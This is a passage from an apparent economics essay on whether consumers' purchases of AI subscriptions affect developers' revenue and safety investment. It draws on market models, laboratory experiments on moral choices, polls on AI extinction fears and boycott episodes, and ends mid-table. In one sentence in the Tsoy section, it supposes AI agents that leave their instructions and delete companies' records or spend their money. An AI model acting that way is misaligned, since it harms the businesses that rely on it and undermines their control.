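Scarcity matters less over several years, because developers can order more chips when demand is strong and fewer when it is weak. In a later version of *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis report that the number of companies selling access to models has grown sharply. A buyer who leaves permanently should therefore reduce total use more, per month of restraint, than one who stops for a single month. Kaufmann and colleagues add that dampening could reverse if today's purchases influence a company's later decisions. For example, a developer that treats weak sales as a sign of weak future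 demand might cancel more capacity than the missing customers would have used.

### Units, revenue and investors

Kaufmann and colleagues measure harm by the quantity produced, which makes sense for meat or petrol. For loss of control, money may matter more than the number of subscriptions, because revenue helps to pay for stronger models. The same equation for supply and demand shows what happens to the industry's revenue when one buyer leaves:

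revenue lost = her payment × (1 + ε_S) / (ε_S + ε_D)

With a demand elasticity of −1.5, cancelling a $20 subscription has these effects:

| Supply elasticity | Share of the reduction in use that remains | Revenue the industry loses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed capacity) | 0% | $13.33 |
| 0.5 | 25% | $15.00 |
| 3 | 67% | $17.78 |
| Unlimited | 100% | $20.00 |

Even with fixed capacity, the industry loses two-thirds of her payment, because replacing her requires a slightly lower price for everyone. It avoids the loss entirely only if someone was already waiting to pay the full price.

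If the demand elasticity is exactly −1, the industry loses the whole $20 regardless of the supply elasticity. Other customers buy more as the price falls, but their total spending stays the same. Demirer and colleagues estimate price elasticities slightly above 1 in absolute value, so the loss would be close to $20. Their estimates are preliminary and cover only the short run, and businesses that pay by use may respond to prices differently from people with a monthly subscription. Still, dampening seems to protect the developers' revenue much less than it protects their sales volume.

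The size of the effect on investors depends on which figures they watch. Those who value a developer by its revenue see most of the loss, but those who count subscribers miss it because a replacement who joined at a lower price keeps the count up. A developer could even cut prices to keep its user numbers growing and impress investors while earning less from each user.

### When unsafe AI harms its buyers

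In the cases discussed so far, buyers prefer a safer product only if they care about strangers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market in which buyers want safety for selfish reasons. One developer sells access to its model to several competing companies, which use it to serve their own customers. In Tsoy's example, a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency's reputation suffers.

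The developer first decides how much to spend on safety. It then bargains with each company over the fee, and the companies decide how much safety training to add themselves before competing for customers. Each company's costs per unit are

a + b / (safety training)^β

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the size of the costs that training can remove, and β determines how quickly training removes them. If the developer does more of the training, the companies do less, but the total never falls. This is a milder kind of offset than dampening, since extra effort by the developer can't make the product less safe.

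Competition makes the companies spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profits. A company with fewer accidents has lower costs, which lets it take business from its rivals. For example, suppose five companies sell quite similar products (a similarity of 0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), and doubling safety training halves the avoidable accident costs. By Tsoy's formulas, the companies aim for nearly twice as much training as would be best for their combined profits. But more competition doesn't always increase safety, because it also reduces profits, leaving each company with less to gain from investing.

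The developer may still spend too little on safety. Its safety work helps every company that uses the model, but it earns only part of that benefit back in fees. The companies might all be better off if they paid it to do more, but each bargains separately, so nobody arranges this. This is a collective action problem even though every company wants a safer model for its own benefit.

Tsoy finds that a legal minimum for safety raises safety spending, though a very strict minimum could make companies stop using the model or drive the developer out of the market. Merely moving part of the companies' existing liability to the developer changes only the fees, because the developer charges the companies for it.

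Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers smaller errors that more training data can reduce. A travel agency has good reason to pay for a chatbot that gives fewer wrong answers, because wrong answers lose it business. It has almost no selfish reason to pay for a lower chance of human extinction. Competition could still reduce the risk of loss of control if the work that prevents smaller errors also prevents loss of control. For example, companies want agents that stay within their instructions, because an agent that doesn't could delete their records or spend their money. But they would pay only for as much reliability as their own losses justify, which may not be enough to keep everyone else safe.

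## Laboratory experiments on small shares in a harm

In Kaufmann and colleagues' theory, a consequentialist buyer holds back less when doing so has less effect. Sales figures can't easily show whether real people do the same, because they don't record what customers thought their purchases would change. In a laboratory, economists can vary how much one person's choice matters while keeping the money on offer the same, and ask people what effect they expected to have. The sums are small, but participants do receive the money and the harm does happen.

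### Ten euros or a mouse

Falk and Szech (2013), in *Morals and Markets*, offered people in Bonn money to let a healthy young mouse be killed. Participants first watched a video of mice dying in a gas chamber. The mice at stake were surplus mice bred for research, and laboratories would normally have killed them all. The experiment therefore saved some, but participants learned this only afterwards.

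Of the 124 people who decided alone, 46% accepted the mouse's death for €10 or less, as Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral* reports.

Others had to bargain. If a buyer and a seller who owned a mouse agreed on a price of up to €20, the mouse died, the seller kept the price and the buyer kept the rest of the €20. Without a deal, neither got anything and the mouse lived. In this market, 72% of sellers accepted €10 or less. In larger markets with seven buyers and nine sellers, 76% did, and the average price fell to €5.10, according to The Local's *Mice games reveal why we sell out our morals* (2013).

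Falk and Szech concluded that markets lower people's moral standards. But a seller who faces a single buyer can save the mouse by refusing, so the two-person market can't test whether people excuse themselves because refusing would be useless. In the larger market, a disappointed buyer could turn to another seller, but that market also differed in many other ways. Irlenbusch and Saxler, in *Social responsibility in market interaction*, quote three explanations that Falk and Szech gave: traders share the guilt, they learn from each other what is normal, and bargaining focuses their attention on money.

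Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, noticed the more basic problem that people who decided alone did so once, while traders played ten rounds. Falk and Szech used the lowest price each seller would accept in any round, so a seller with a 10% chance of giving in during any one round would have a 65% chance of giving in at least once.

To separate the effect of the market from that of repetition, Bartling and colleagues ran a new experiment with 604 students in Zurich. Participants could take a share of 20 Swiss francs or let the experimenters donate 60 francs, enough for a leprosy patient's operation in India. Some pairs bargained over the money for up to three minutes, while in others one member decided for both, and each kind of pair played either once or ten times. The experiment reproduced the original gap between one-off private decisions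 and repeated trading, but showed that repetition caused it rather than the market. This may be the more relevant finding for a monthly subscriber, who could give in at any of twelve renewals a year.

The falling price is also weak evidence of moral decline. In *Where to Look for the Morals in Markets?*, Sutter, Huber and colleagues (2016) set up markets in which each trade cancelled a donation for measles vaccine. People traded less than in markets without this harm, but prices hardly differed and depended mainly on the numbers of buyers and sellers. With nine sellers competing for seven buyers, the price in the mouse experiment would probably have fallen regardless of how the sellers felt about the mice.

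### When refusing probably saves nothing

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, removed the bargaining. They divided 128 people into groups of eight and assigned eight mice to each group. The members of each group chose simultaneously between €10 and nothing. If anyone took the money, all eight mice died. There was still one mouse per person and €10 for each person who accepted it, but refusing the money would probably not save any mice.

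In these groups, 58.6% took the money, compared with 46.0% of the 124 people who decided alone about one mouse. (The 124 are probably the same people as in the 2013 paper, since the numbers match.) All the mice in the groups died. The difference between 46.0% and 58.6% is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), but a second experiment found a larger one. Given a choice between keeping €10 and sending €15 to a charity for children with cancer, 39.7% of people kept the money when deciding alone. In groups of eight, where one person keeping the money cancelled the whole €120 donation, 58.3% kept it.

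Falk and colleagues explain the choice with a simple model. Let q be the chance that the other seven all refuse, and let c be how bad the person thinks the death of eight mice would be, measured in multiples of what €10 is worth to her. Refusing prevents the deaths only with probability q, so someone who cares about effects takes the money if

qc ≤ 1

An impartial translator makes the same comparison when she weighs the benefit of a better model against δNL, with δ in place of q.

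Participants greatly overestimated q, the chance that all seven others would refuse. The median guess was about 10%, but since 41.4% of people refused, the actual chance was about 0.2%. At 10%, refusing saves 0.8 mice in expectation, nearly as many as when deciding alone, while at 0.2% it saves about a sixtieth of a mouse. This overestimate may be one reason why the group setting didn't change more people's minds.

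People who thought they were more likely to be pivotal took the money less often. This doesn't prove that their beliefs drove their choices, because people may assume that others will choose as they do. Better evidence comes from a surprise second round of the charity game, which participants played after learning the first round's results. The share keeping the money rose by 12.5 percentage points in groups and by less than one point among people deciding alone. A person whose estimate of q had fallen by ten points was about four points more likely to keep the money.

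Among participants in the mouse experiment who were certain that refusing would save no mice, 17.9% still refused. Falk and colleagues estimate that about 14% of people refuse as a rule, whether or not it makes a difference. For everyone else, the model implies that strong concern can have almost no visible effect on behavior. It puts the average moral cost of eight dead mice at about €71 per person, and predicts that only 8.9% would kill all eight for €10 if the decision were theirs alone. Those two figures are much less reliable than the 58.6%, because they depend on an assumed distribution of moral costs and on the few participants who thought they were very likely to be pivotal.

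The size of the effect can't be extrapolated to a market with 100 million customers. In the experiment, one selfish person was enough to kill all the mice, so the chance of being pivotal shrinks rapidly as the group grows. With 70 other people instead of seven, and the same share refusing, that chance would be less than one in 10^26. But a developer's decisions don't depend on unanimous restraint, and in the earlier example of a training run, the number of other customers didn't affect the chance that one payment would tip the decision.

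### The replacement excuse and social norms

Falk and colleagues also had 240 people make the charity choice one after another, knowing what those before them had done. About 32% took the money while the donation could still go ahead, compared with about 95% once somebody had cancelled it. In the first round, 28 of the 30 groups lost the donation.

This comes close to measuring the replacement excuse directly, and the translator, too, can see that many other people are already paying. But in the experiment, the first person to take the money caused all of the harm, so the people who took it afterward added nothing and knew it. A customer who subscribes after 100 million others may still add to the risk.

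Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, studied when people use the excuse that someone else could do the same. Their results are consistent with a clear social norm limiting the excuse's influence. An earlier version of the paper (2017) made the stronger claim that people don't use the excuse where a norm marks the selfish act as immoral, but are more inclined to act selfishly where there is no such norm and someone else could do the same.

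Falk and colleagues' charity experiment is hard to reconcile with the stronger version. Most people would presumably disapprove of keeping €10 at the expense of children with cancer, yet far more people kept it when they could blame the group. The cautious version therefore seems safer. On either version, AI customers should find the excuse easy to use, because a product with more than a billion weekly users plainly doesn't face a widespread norm against using it.

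The mouse markets also limited each trader to one mouse, so an unscrupulous buyer could replace only one scrupulous buyer. AI customers have no such limit, so one company can buy as much computing time as thousands of individuals give up, if the developer has the capacity. A few unconcerned buyers could therefore undo the restraint of many concerned ones.

### Paying more to spare a third party

The translator's choice between developers is closer to the experiment in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (Bartling, Weber and Yao, 2015). In its laboratory market, firms could make a product cheaply in a way that harmed third parties, or spend more to reduce the harm. In Switzerland, many buyers and firms persistently preferred the less harmful product, and it sold at a higher price.

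Chinese and Swiss participants cared about others to a similar degree outside the market, but the Chinese participants showed less concern in markets, according to *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (2014), the Tinbergen Institute's announcement of a talk on the research. In both countries, buyers showed less concern than people making a comparable choice individually, though the difference was much smaller in Switzerland. A survey that found people in two countries equally worried about AI would therefore be a poor guide to whether they would buy equally carefully.

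Bartling, Valero and Weber gave consumers in a laboratory experiment different incomes and found that higher incomes increased the share of socially responsible purchases. So a company or a well-paid professional may be more willing than the translator to accept a worse model.

These results show that some people will pay to avoid harming strangers even while competing in a market. But the laboratory buyers knew which product did less harm, whereas the translator has to guess which developer is safer, and her purchase changes the probability of a harm that may never happen. The results are therefore much weaker evidence that people would pay for a tiny reduction in an uncertain risk.

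### Reaching a target together

In a *collective-risk experiment*, a group risks losing its money unless its members together contribute enough. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced the design. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, each of six players started with €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, they lost their remaining money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%.

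If every player contributes an equal share of the target, €20, each keeps €20 for certain. If they contribute nothing and miss the target, each keeps an average of €4 when the risk is 90%, €20 when it is 50% and €36 when it is 10%. On average, players therefore keep more by missing the target at 10%, and the same amount either way at 50%. At 90%, they keep far more by reaching it, yet only about half of the groups did. Across all three risk levels, most groups failed.

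*Resource heterogeneity* later repeated the 90% version and compared it with games in which players started with different amounts, from €20 to €60. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* reports that poorer players contributed disproportionately. AI customers' spending varies far more than this, and small customers couldn't make up for the largest ones.

*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes an experiment on group size, communication and types of player. Exchanging feelings and expectations led to better outcomes, even in culturally mixed groups. It helped cooperative players persevere when their group had fallen behind, but had no effect on committed free riders.

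### When nobody knows the threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when players don't know how much their group must contribute to avoid a loss. They divided 400 students in Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed too few chips, each player lost a further sum.

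In the simplest version, the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15. If the other nine players contribute 15 chips each, the tenth can prevent the loss by doing the same. Her 15 chips cost €6 and save her €15, so even a selfish player should contribute.

In another version, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and a spinning wheel determined it afterwards. The group's cheap chips come to exactly 100, so only expensive chips can reduce the risk. Each one lowers the probability of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player, on top of the usual €0.05. It therefore returns €0.20 to the player who buys it and €2 to the whole group:

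€0.20 < €1 < €2

This game has the same structure as the translator's problem, δL < b < δNL, but uses real money. Each player would finish with €30 if everyone contributed every chip, and with €16 if nobody contributed. The €30 includes a €20 reserve that players couldn't spend on chips.

Two further versions made the size of the loss uncertain, at anywhere from €10 to €20, with and without a known threshold:

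| What players did not know | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 150.9 |
| Size of the loss | 10 of 10 | 155.5 |
| Threshold | 0 of 10 | 77.2 |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 79.9 |

Uncertainty about the threshold also made players less likely to keep their promises. Before contributing, players could announce a non-binding pledge. When they knew the threshold, 98% contributed at least what they had pledged. When they knew the size of the loss but not the threshold, they pledged slightly more on average, 15.8 chips each, but 82% contributed less than they had pledged.

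Not all participants became selfish, however. In that version, 30% contributed nothing, but 36% contributed exactly ten chips, the number they could buy cheaply. The second group resembles customers who will switch to a more careful developer once its model is about as good, but won't give up much to do so.

Other experiments have supported the main finding. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews several in which cooperation collapsed when players didn't know the threshold, though an uncertain threshold still produced more cooperation than no threshold. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg found that the degree of uncertainty matters. Groups were predicted to succeed when it is small and fail when it is large, and behaviour changed sharply around the predicted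 dividing line. With the payoffs from the 2012 game, an expensive chip pays for itself only if the possible thresholds span fewer than about 16 chips, whereas in that experiment they spanned 100.

For AI spending, nobody can give even a range. Uncertainty about the loss did no damage in the experiment, but every possible loss there was large enough to be worth preventing. The finding is less reassuring for AI, because people disagree about whether AI poses a serious danger at all.

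The probabilities are also very different. One expensive chip changed the chance of the loss by one percentage point, about two billion times the effect of the translator's annual subscription in the earlier illustration. Even knowing the exact threshold might not help in so large a market. Of the 200 players who knew the threshold, two contributed far less than they had pledged, and each caused a group of ten to fail. At that rate, 100 million customers would include a million defectors, and no ordinary customer could expect her own contribution to make up the shortfall.

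## What buyers say they believe and would pay

Researchers can ask AI customers how dangerous they think the technology is, whether they think their own payments matter, and what they would pay for a different product. But survey respondents, unlike the participants in the experiments, lose nothing by giving a noble answer.

### How many people fear a catastrophe

Several polls in 2026 asked Americans whether AI might wipe out humanity. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument from May 29 to June 3. The research firm Public First polled 2,064 adults online for Politico from September 13 to 15, according to TheBlaze's *Poll* (2026). Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed on September 30. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose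 more data centers* reports an October poll by Ipsos for ABC News and The Washington Post.

The answers depend heavily on the question:

| Source | View | Share who held it |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| TheBlaze | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| TheBlaze | At least a significant risk that AI destroys humanity | 37% |
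| The Pulse of NH | A high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% |
| Jain | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |

Most Americans agree there is something to worry about, but only about a third call the risk significant, high or likely. Timing may also have affected the answers, since Public First polled while warnings from current and former Anthropic employees were in the headlines, three months after the voters Jain surveyed had answered.

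People who fear for human survival may be thinking of terrorists or dictators rather than loss of control. When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from September 16 to 18, most were worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more were worried about misuse.

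Buyers may not hold the belief very firmly either. Only 6% of Jain's voters named AI as one of their top two political issues, and 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't name AI, which is more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction. The drawbacks of a worse model and the small effect of one purchase can't explain why they didn't name AI, because naming it required no purchase or sacrifice. Some may expect extinction in the distant future, or think that politicians can't prevent it. But many probably don't mean "likely" as literally as an insurer would, and a buyer who holds the belief that loosely won't pay much to act on it.

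### Whether worried people use AI less

Americans overall have become more concerned about AI while using it more. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* compares a Quinnipiac phone poll of 1,397 adults in March 2026 with one from April 2025. The share who thought AI did more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. The share who had used AI for research also rose, from 37% to 51%, and the share who had never used it fell from 33% to 27%. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) describes the same mix of concern and use in August, with regular users asking AI about their health and their budgets.

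These are averages, so the people who took up AI may not be the people who became more worried. Comparing age groups helps a little. About 66% of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. But in the Ipsos poll, people under 30 were also more likely to say AI was bad for society (65%, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and older).

Ipsos also asked whether AI was good or bad for respondents personally. Anyone who thinks AI is good for her but bad for society is in the translator's position, or close to it. 57% said AI was bad for society and 50% said it was good for them. Those shares add up to 107%, so at least 7% of the Americans polled gave both answers, and as many as 50% could have. The poll doesn't show that most people see a conflict between their own interests and everyone else's. Many may think AI is good for both or bad for both.

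*Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted in February, which found that 51% never used one. The survey offered these non-users five possible reasons. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60%, worry about personal information for 54% and doubts about accuracy for 45%. None of the five reasons concerned harm to other people, so the survey can't show how many people abstain for fear of a catastrophe. Only 14% said fear of other people's judgement was at least a minor reason, which fits the earlier suggestion that no strong social norm discourages AI use.

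Malwarebytes, which sells security software, asked people whether they had stopped using particular products over privacy rather than catastrophic risk. According to Kenh14's *Hơn 40% người dùng quay lưng với ChatGPT và Gemini*, 43% said they had given up ChatGPT and 42% Gemini. That is hard to believe of ordinary customers, since ChatGPT was growing so fast at the time. In the same survey, 44% said they had given up Instagram, so the respondents were probably far more cautious than most people or exaggerated how careful they were.

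### Whether people think their own purchases count

Worried customers might keep buying because they feel powerless. To find out how common that feeling is, Kaufmann and colleagues surveyed 2,000 American consumers in October 2023 through Prolific, which recruits people for online studies. They asked each person about one of eight goods. For example, some people imagined cutting their own fuel use from 400 gallons a year to 200, then said whether the world's fuel consumption would fall by more than 200 gallons, exactly 200, less than 200 or not at all, or would rise.

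On average across the goods, 54% of people expected total consumption to fall by exactly the amount they gave up. 38% expected it to fall by less, as the theory of dampening predicts, and 7% expected it to fall by more. The average person thought the market would offset only about 28% of what they gave up.

Four of the questions were about switching, such as from new clothes to second-hand ones or from conventional coffee to fair trade. These are the closest to the translator's choice. 34% of people expected the effect of switching to be dampened, and 59% of those, or about 20% of everyone asked, expected no effect at all. About 30% of everyone asked expected no effect from simply consuming less.

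When people explained their answers, about 10% of the whole sample gave the replacement excuse, that others would take up what they gave up. About 15% said that they were too small to matter. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that someone in the second group might change her mind on hearing that she has an effect in expectation, which is the point of Kagan's chicken example.

Feeling powerless stops people from acting only if they care about results, so the researchers also asked what people would pay to reduce their own contribution to one of four harms: carbon emissions, non-recyclable waste, animal suffering and low wages. The reduction lowered the world's total by the same amount in one scenario and left it unchanged in the other. Half of the respondents would pay for the reduction only if it lowered the total. Only 19% valued the two reductions equally, close to the roughly 14% who refused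 on principle in the mouse experiment.

If the answers to the two parts of the survey are unrelated, about one person in ten both expects switching to achieve nothing and would pay nothing for an action that has no effect. For consuming less, the share is about one in seven. This sense of powerlessness could explain why some people do nothing, but it is too rare to explain why most do nothing.

The questions about consumption don't rule out another kind of powerlessness. Someone may be sure that the 200 gallons she doesn't burn reduce the world's total by that amount, and still think they make no difference to the climate. The translator can likewise be certain that OpenAI will receive $20 less and doubt that the risk will fall. But people's answers about money suggest that most don't dismiss small effects. In the scenario where the reduction was effective, 86% of respondents would pay something,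 and the median offer was $50 to prevent one ton of carbon dioxide, which is also an imperceptible amount on a global scale.

None of the eight goods was an AI model. Kaufmann and colleagues found that young people were among the most likely to expect a dampened effect. Young people are also the heaviest users of chatbots, so AI customers may feel more powerless than this sample did. Fear of extinction could add to that sense of powerlessness. The 17% of Americans who told Public First that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity may see little point in avoiding one developer when any of the others could cause the same catastrophe.

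### What AI users say they would pay

A *stated preference* is what people say they would choose or pay, rather than what they actually buy. Researchers often measure it with a choice experiment, in which people choose repeatedly between invented products that differ in price and a few features. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports one with 1,999 American users of AI assistants, recruited through Prolific in June 2026. Zou, who works for a company, Profound, rather than a university, weighted the answers to match the age and education of AI users nationally. But people who answer online surveys for money may still differ from other users in ways that weighting can't correct.

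Each person made six choices between two subscription plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans differed in monthly price, and in whether people at the company might read the user's conversations, whether the company would train its models on them and whether answers would contain sponsored content. Because Zou varied these at random, she could estimate how much each one affected people's choices. If removing a feature makes a plan as much more attractive as a price cut of $5 would, then avoiding the feature is worth $5 a month:

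| Protection | Value per month | Share of choices in which it was the main reason |
|---|---|---|
| No human review of conversations | $11.20 | 29% |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | 16% |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | 16% |

Price was the main reason for the other choices (38%). People cared more about privacy when the task was sensitive. They valued avoiding human review at $9.45 for tasks they considered harmless and $15.24 for the most sensitive ones.

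These numbers look too high as predictions of what people would really pay. They add up to $20.63, slightly more than the full price of ChatGPT Plus, and only 32% of ChatGPT's users in the sample had any paid plan. One reason may be that Zou left out the choices in which people took neither plan, so the estimates describe what matters to people once they are taking some plan. Zou treats the figures as relative values, not market prices, and their order is more believable than their size.

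More than 80% of users said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Even if everyone who paid was concerned, more than three-quarters of the concerned users had never paid for such a plan.

People who say they worry about strangers reading their conversations mostly don't pay to prevent it, and the collective action problem can't explain why. If the translator pays for this privacy, she gets the whole benefit whatever other customers do, and she can't get it by leaving them to pay. So some customers who say they fear loss of control but keep buying the most capable model would probably do the same even if the entire risk fell on them.

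Free riding could still reduce action further once the harm falls on others. The 18% also doesn't include everyone who acts, since some protections are free, such as deleting old conversations. And a concerned user may not have found a paid plan that offered what she wanted. The share who would act to prevent a catastrophe could be higher, because some people make sacrifices for others that they wouldn't make for their own privacy.

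All three of Zou's features protect the buyer. Keeping one's conversations out of training also withholds a little material from the company's next model, but users valued that protection least. An experiment closer to the translator's choice would add a feature that protects strangers, such as an independent inspector's rating of how well each developer guards against loss of control. In the earlier illustration, giving up the better model would cost the translator $50 a year, or just over $4 a month. Users said they would pay more than that to avoid either human review or advertisements, but Zou's results don't show whether they would pay as much to protect other people.

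### Missing information and missing trust

Zou thinks people fail to protect their privacy mainly because they don't know enough. About 60% of users didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. She counted how many of five protective steps each person had taken, from using temporary chats to paying for a more private plan. With other differences held constant, people who knew the training policy had taken 0.34 more steps. Each additional point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with 0.17 more steps.

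Knowing the policy predicts as many extra protective steps as two more points of concern. About 80% of users rated their concern 4 or 5, so most of them differ by at most one point, and knowledge better predicts which of them act. But users at the top of the scale took about 0.67 more steps than those at the bottom, twice the difference between users who knew the policy and those who didn't. Zou's conclusion that protective behaviour follows knowledge and not concern is therefore too strong.

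Knowledge may also be a result of caution rather than its cause. A person who wants to protect her conversations will look up the policy, and may come across it while changing her settings. Even if knowledge is the cause, a third of a point on a five-point scale is a small improvement, and all the factors Zou measured explain only 18% of the differences between people when combined. Telling customers the facts would probably help a little.

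Customers are likely to know even less about loss of control. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) presented 960 Americans with scenarios, based on real incidents, about an invented chatbot. Participants were widely aware of failures in a chatbot's answers, such as made-up facts. They were often unaware of failures that come from a developer's earlier decisions about design and release, such as collecting data improperly. How carefully to test a model before release is also one of these earlier decisions, and customers may learn nothing about it from using the model.

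A user who wants to know whether a company trains on her conversations can check its terms and change a setting, but the terms don't show which developer is less likely to lose control of its models. If people buy the riskier product because they can't tell which one it is, better information about developers would change their behaviour, but it wouldn't reduce free riding.

Customers may rely on their general impression of a company. Among users who ranked both, 59% trusted Claude more than ChatGPT, yet 7% of users had Claude as their main assistant and 58% had ChatGPT. Four in five had tried a second assistant, so the gap isn't because people had never considered an alternative. Trust in this survey was mostly about handling personal information, and it was closely tied to experience. Of those who had used Claude, 76% placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41%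 of those who had only heard of it. Zou can't tell whether using a product creates trust or trusting people choose the product. If use creates trust, a customer who thinks her developer is the careful one may think so only because she likes its model.

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Someone who thinks all the developers are reckless has no careful one to switch to, so they may still buy whichever model works best, even if they are very worried, well informed and have no wish to leave the cost to others.

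Such a person might look to the government instead. In the same poll, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. When asked about the industry's pace, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. These answers fit the earlier comparison with voting, which suggested that worried people would support strict rules while buying the best product. But supporting a rule in a poll commits people to no more than expressing concern does. A standard would apply to every developer, so customers wouldn't have to work out which one to trust.

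## What buyers did when the harm fell on others

Sales records, unlike surveys, show what people do with their own money. But sales may rise because of buyers' ethical concerns, price, advertising or a better place on the shelf, and telling these causes apart usually takes an experiment.

### A Fair Trade label on coffee

*Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, 2015) reports an experiment in 26 American grocery stores in 2008 and 2009. The Fair Trade scheme guarantees farmers in poor countries a minimum price plus a premium, which was 20 cents a pound for coffee. The stores sold two certified coffees from self-service bins, a French Roast at $11.99 a pound and a blend at $10.99. Neither cost more than similar uncertified coffees.

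In the first test, half of the stores put a two-inch Fair Trade label on both bins for four weeks. The other half used a label of the same size and colour that showed only the supplier's brand name, and then the stores swapped labels for another four weeks. The researchers matched the stores in pairs and randomly chose which one in each pair started with the Fair Trade label. A holiday or a cold week would have affected both groups alike, so any difference in sales should come from what the label meant to shoppers. The two coffees sold 8 to 10% more with the Fair Trade label, depending on the statistical method.

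In the second test, the stores raised both prices by $1 a pound and explained the increase with a label that read "A Fair Price to Support Fair Trade!" Sales of the French Roast hardly changed. Sales of the blend fell by about 30%, and some of its buyers apparently moved to the only other coffee at $10.99.

During ordinary promotions, a 1% change in the price of one of these coffees changed its sales by about 4%. Without the label, an 8% price rise would therefore probably have cut sales of the French Roast by more than a quarter. The estimate for the French Roast with the label is imprecise, but even the largest fall that fits the data, 13%, is much smaller. Its buyers seem to have accepted the higher price because of the label. Sales of the blend fell almost as much as they would have without the label, perhaps because people who choose the cheapest coffee have less money to spare.

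An 8% premium on a $20 subscription would be $1.60 a month. In the earlier illustration, the better model was worth just over $4 a month to the translator, so she would give up proportionally more by switching to the careful developer than the French Roast buyers did. The stores were also in parts of New England where about a quarter of residents had graduate degrees, and shoppers elsewhere may be less willing to pay a premium.

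### Saying and buying

In a 2006 survey that Hainmueller and colleagues review, more than 75% of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents a pound extra for Fair Trade, and more than half said they would pay an extra dollar. Yet a few years later, Fair Trade coffee had only slightly more than 3% of the retail market. *The Socially Conscious Consumer* (Hainmueller and Hiscox, 2015) describes the same gap for clothes, where shoppers say they care deeply about sweatshops but the market for ethically made goods is small.

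Comparing 75% with 3% makes people seem more dishonest than they are, though some no doubt exaggerate to look good. The survey asked about coffees that differed only in certification and price, while real shoppers also care about flavour and can buy only what the store stocks.

In the 26 stores, the two certified coffees normally made up about 18% of bulk coffee sales. Even if the Fair Trade label raised that share by a tenth, customers still chose uncertified coffee about four-fifths of the time, although the certified coffees cost no more. Some may not have noticed the label, but others must have preferred a different coffee. The translator is in much the same position, since the better model doesn't come from the careful developer.

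The experiment can't show what the French Roast buyers were thinking. Some may have worked out that farmers would gain, while others may just have enjoyed the feeling of helping, which doesn't depend on how the market responds. A consequentialist buyer would pay only for the first reason. The experiment is therefore evidence that shoppers will pay for ethical products, but it provides little evidence of whether they believe one purchase makes a difference.

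### How the campaign against ChatGPT began

In early 2026, a campaign called QuitGPT tried to persuade AI customers to change their purchases for the sake of other people, though it had little to do with loss of control. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reports that the campaign began after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports President Trump. The organisers also objected that US immigration officers were using a tool built on GPT-4 to screen job applications, according to Qubit's *Politikai okokból hirdettek bojkottot a ChatGPT ellen az USA-ban* (2026).

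According to Qubit, which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, the campaign started in January. A video by Scott Galloway, a marketing professor at New York University, had inspired the organisers. Galloway argued that mass cancellations could eventually affect share prices, and that large companies respond more to share prices than to principles. Some of those who joined complained that GPT-5.2 didn't work well enough.

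QuitGPT said on its website that it targeted ChatGPT because the product was losing market share and many of its young, progressive users didn't know about the alternatives. The campaigners hoped to make an example of OpenAI so that other executives would hesitate to support Trump. The campaign could succeed as a signal to those executives without reducing the total amount of AI people bought.

### The weekend of the Pentagon agreement

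On Friday, February 27, OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's refusal to accept its terms. The next day, Americans deleted the ChatGPT app at a rate that made headlines. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, gives estimates from the app-tracking company Sensor Tower:

| ChatGPT's app in the United States | Change |
|---|---|
| Uninstalls on Saturday, compared with Friday | +295% |
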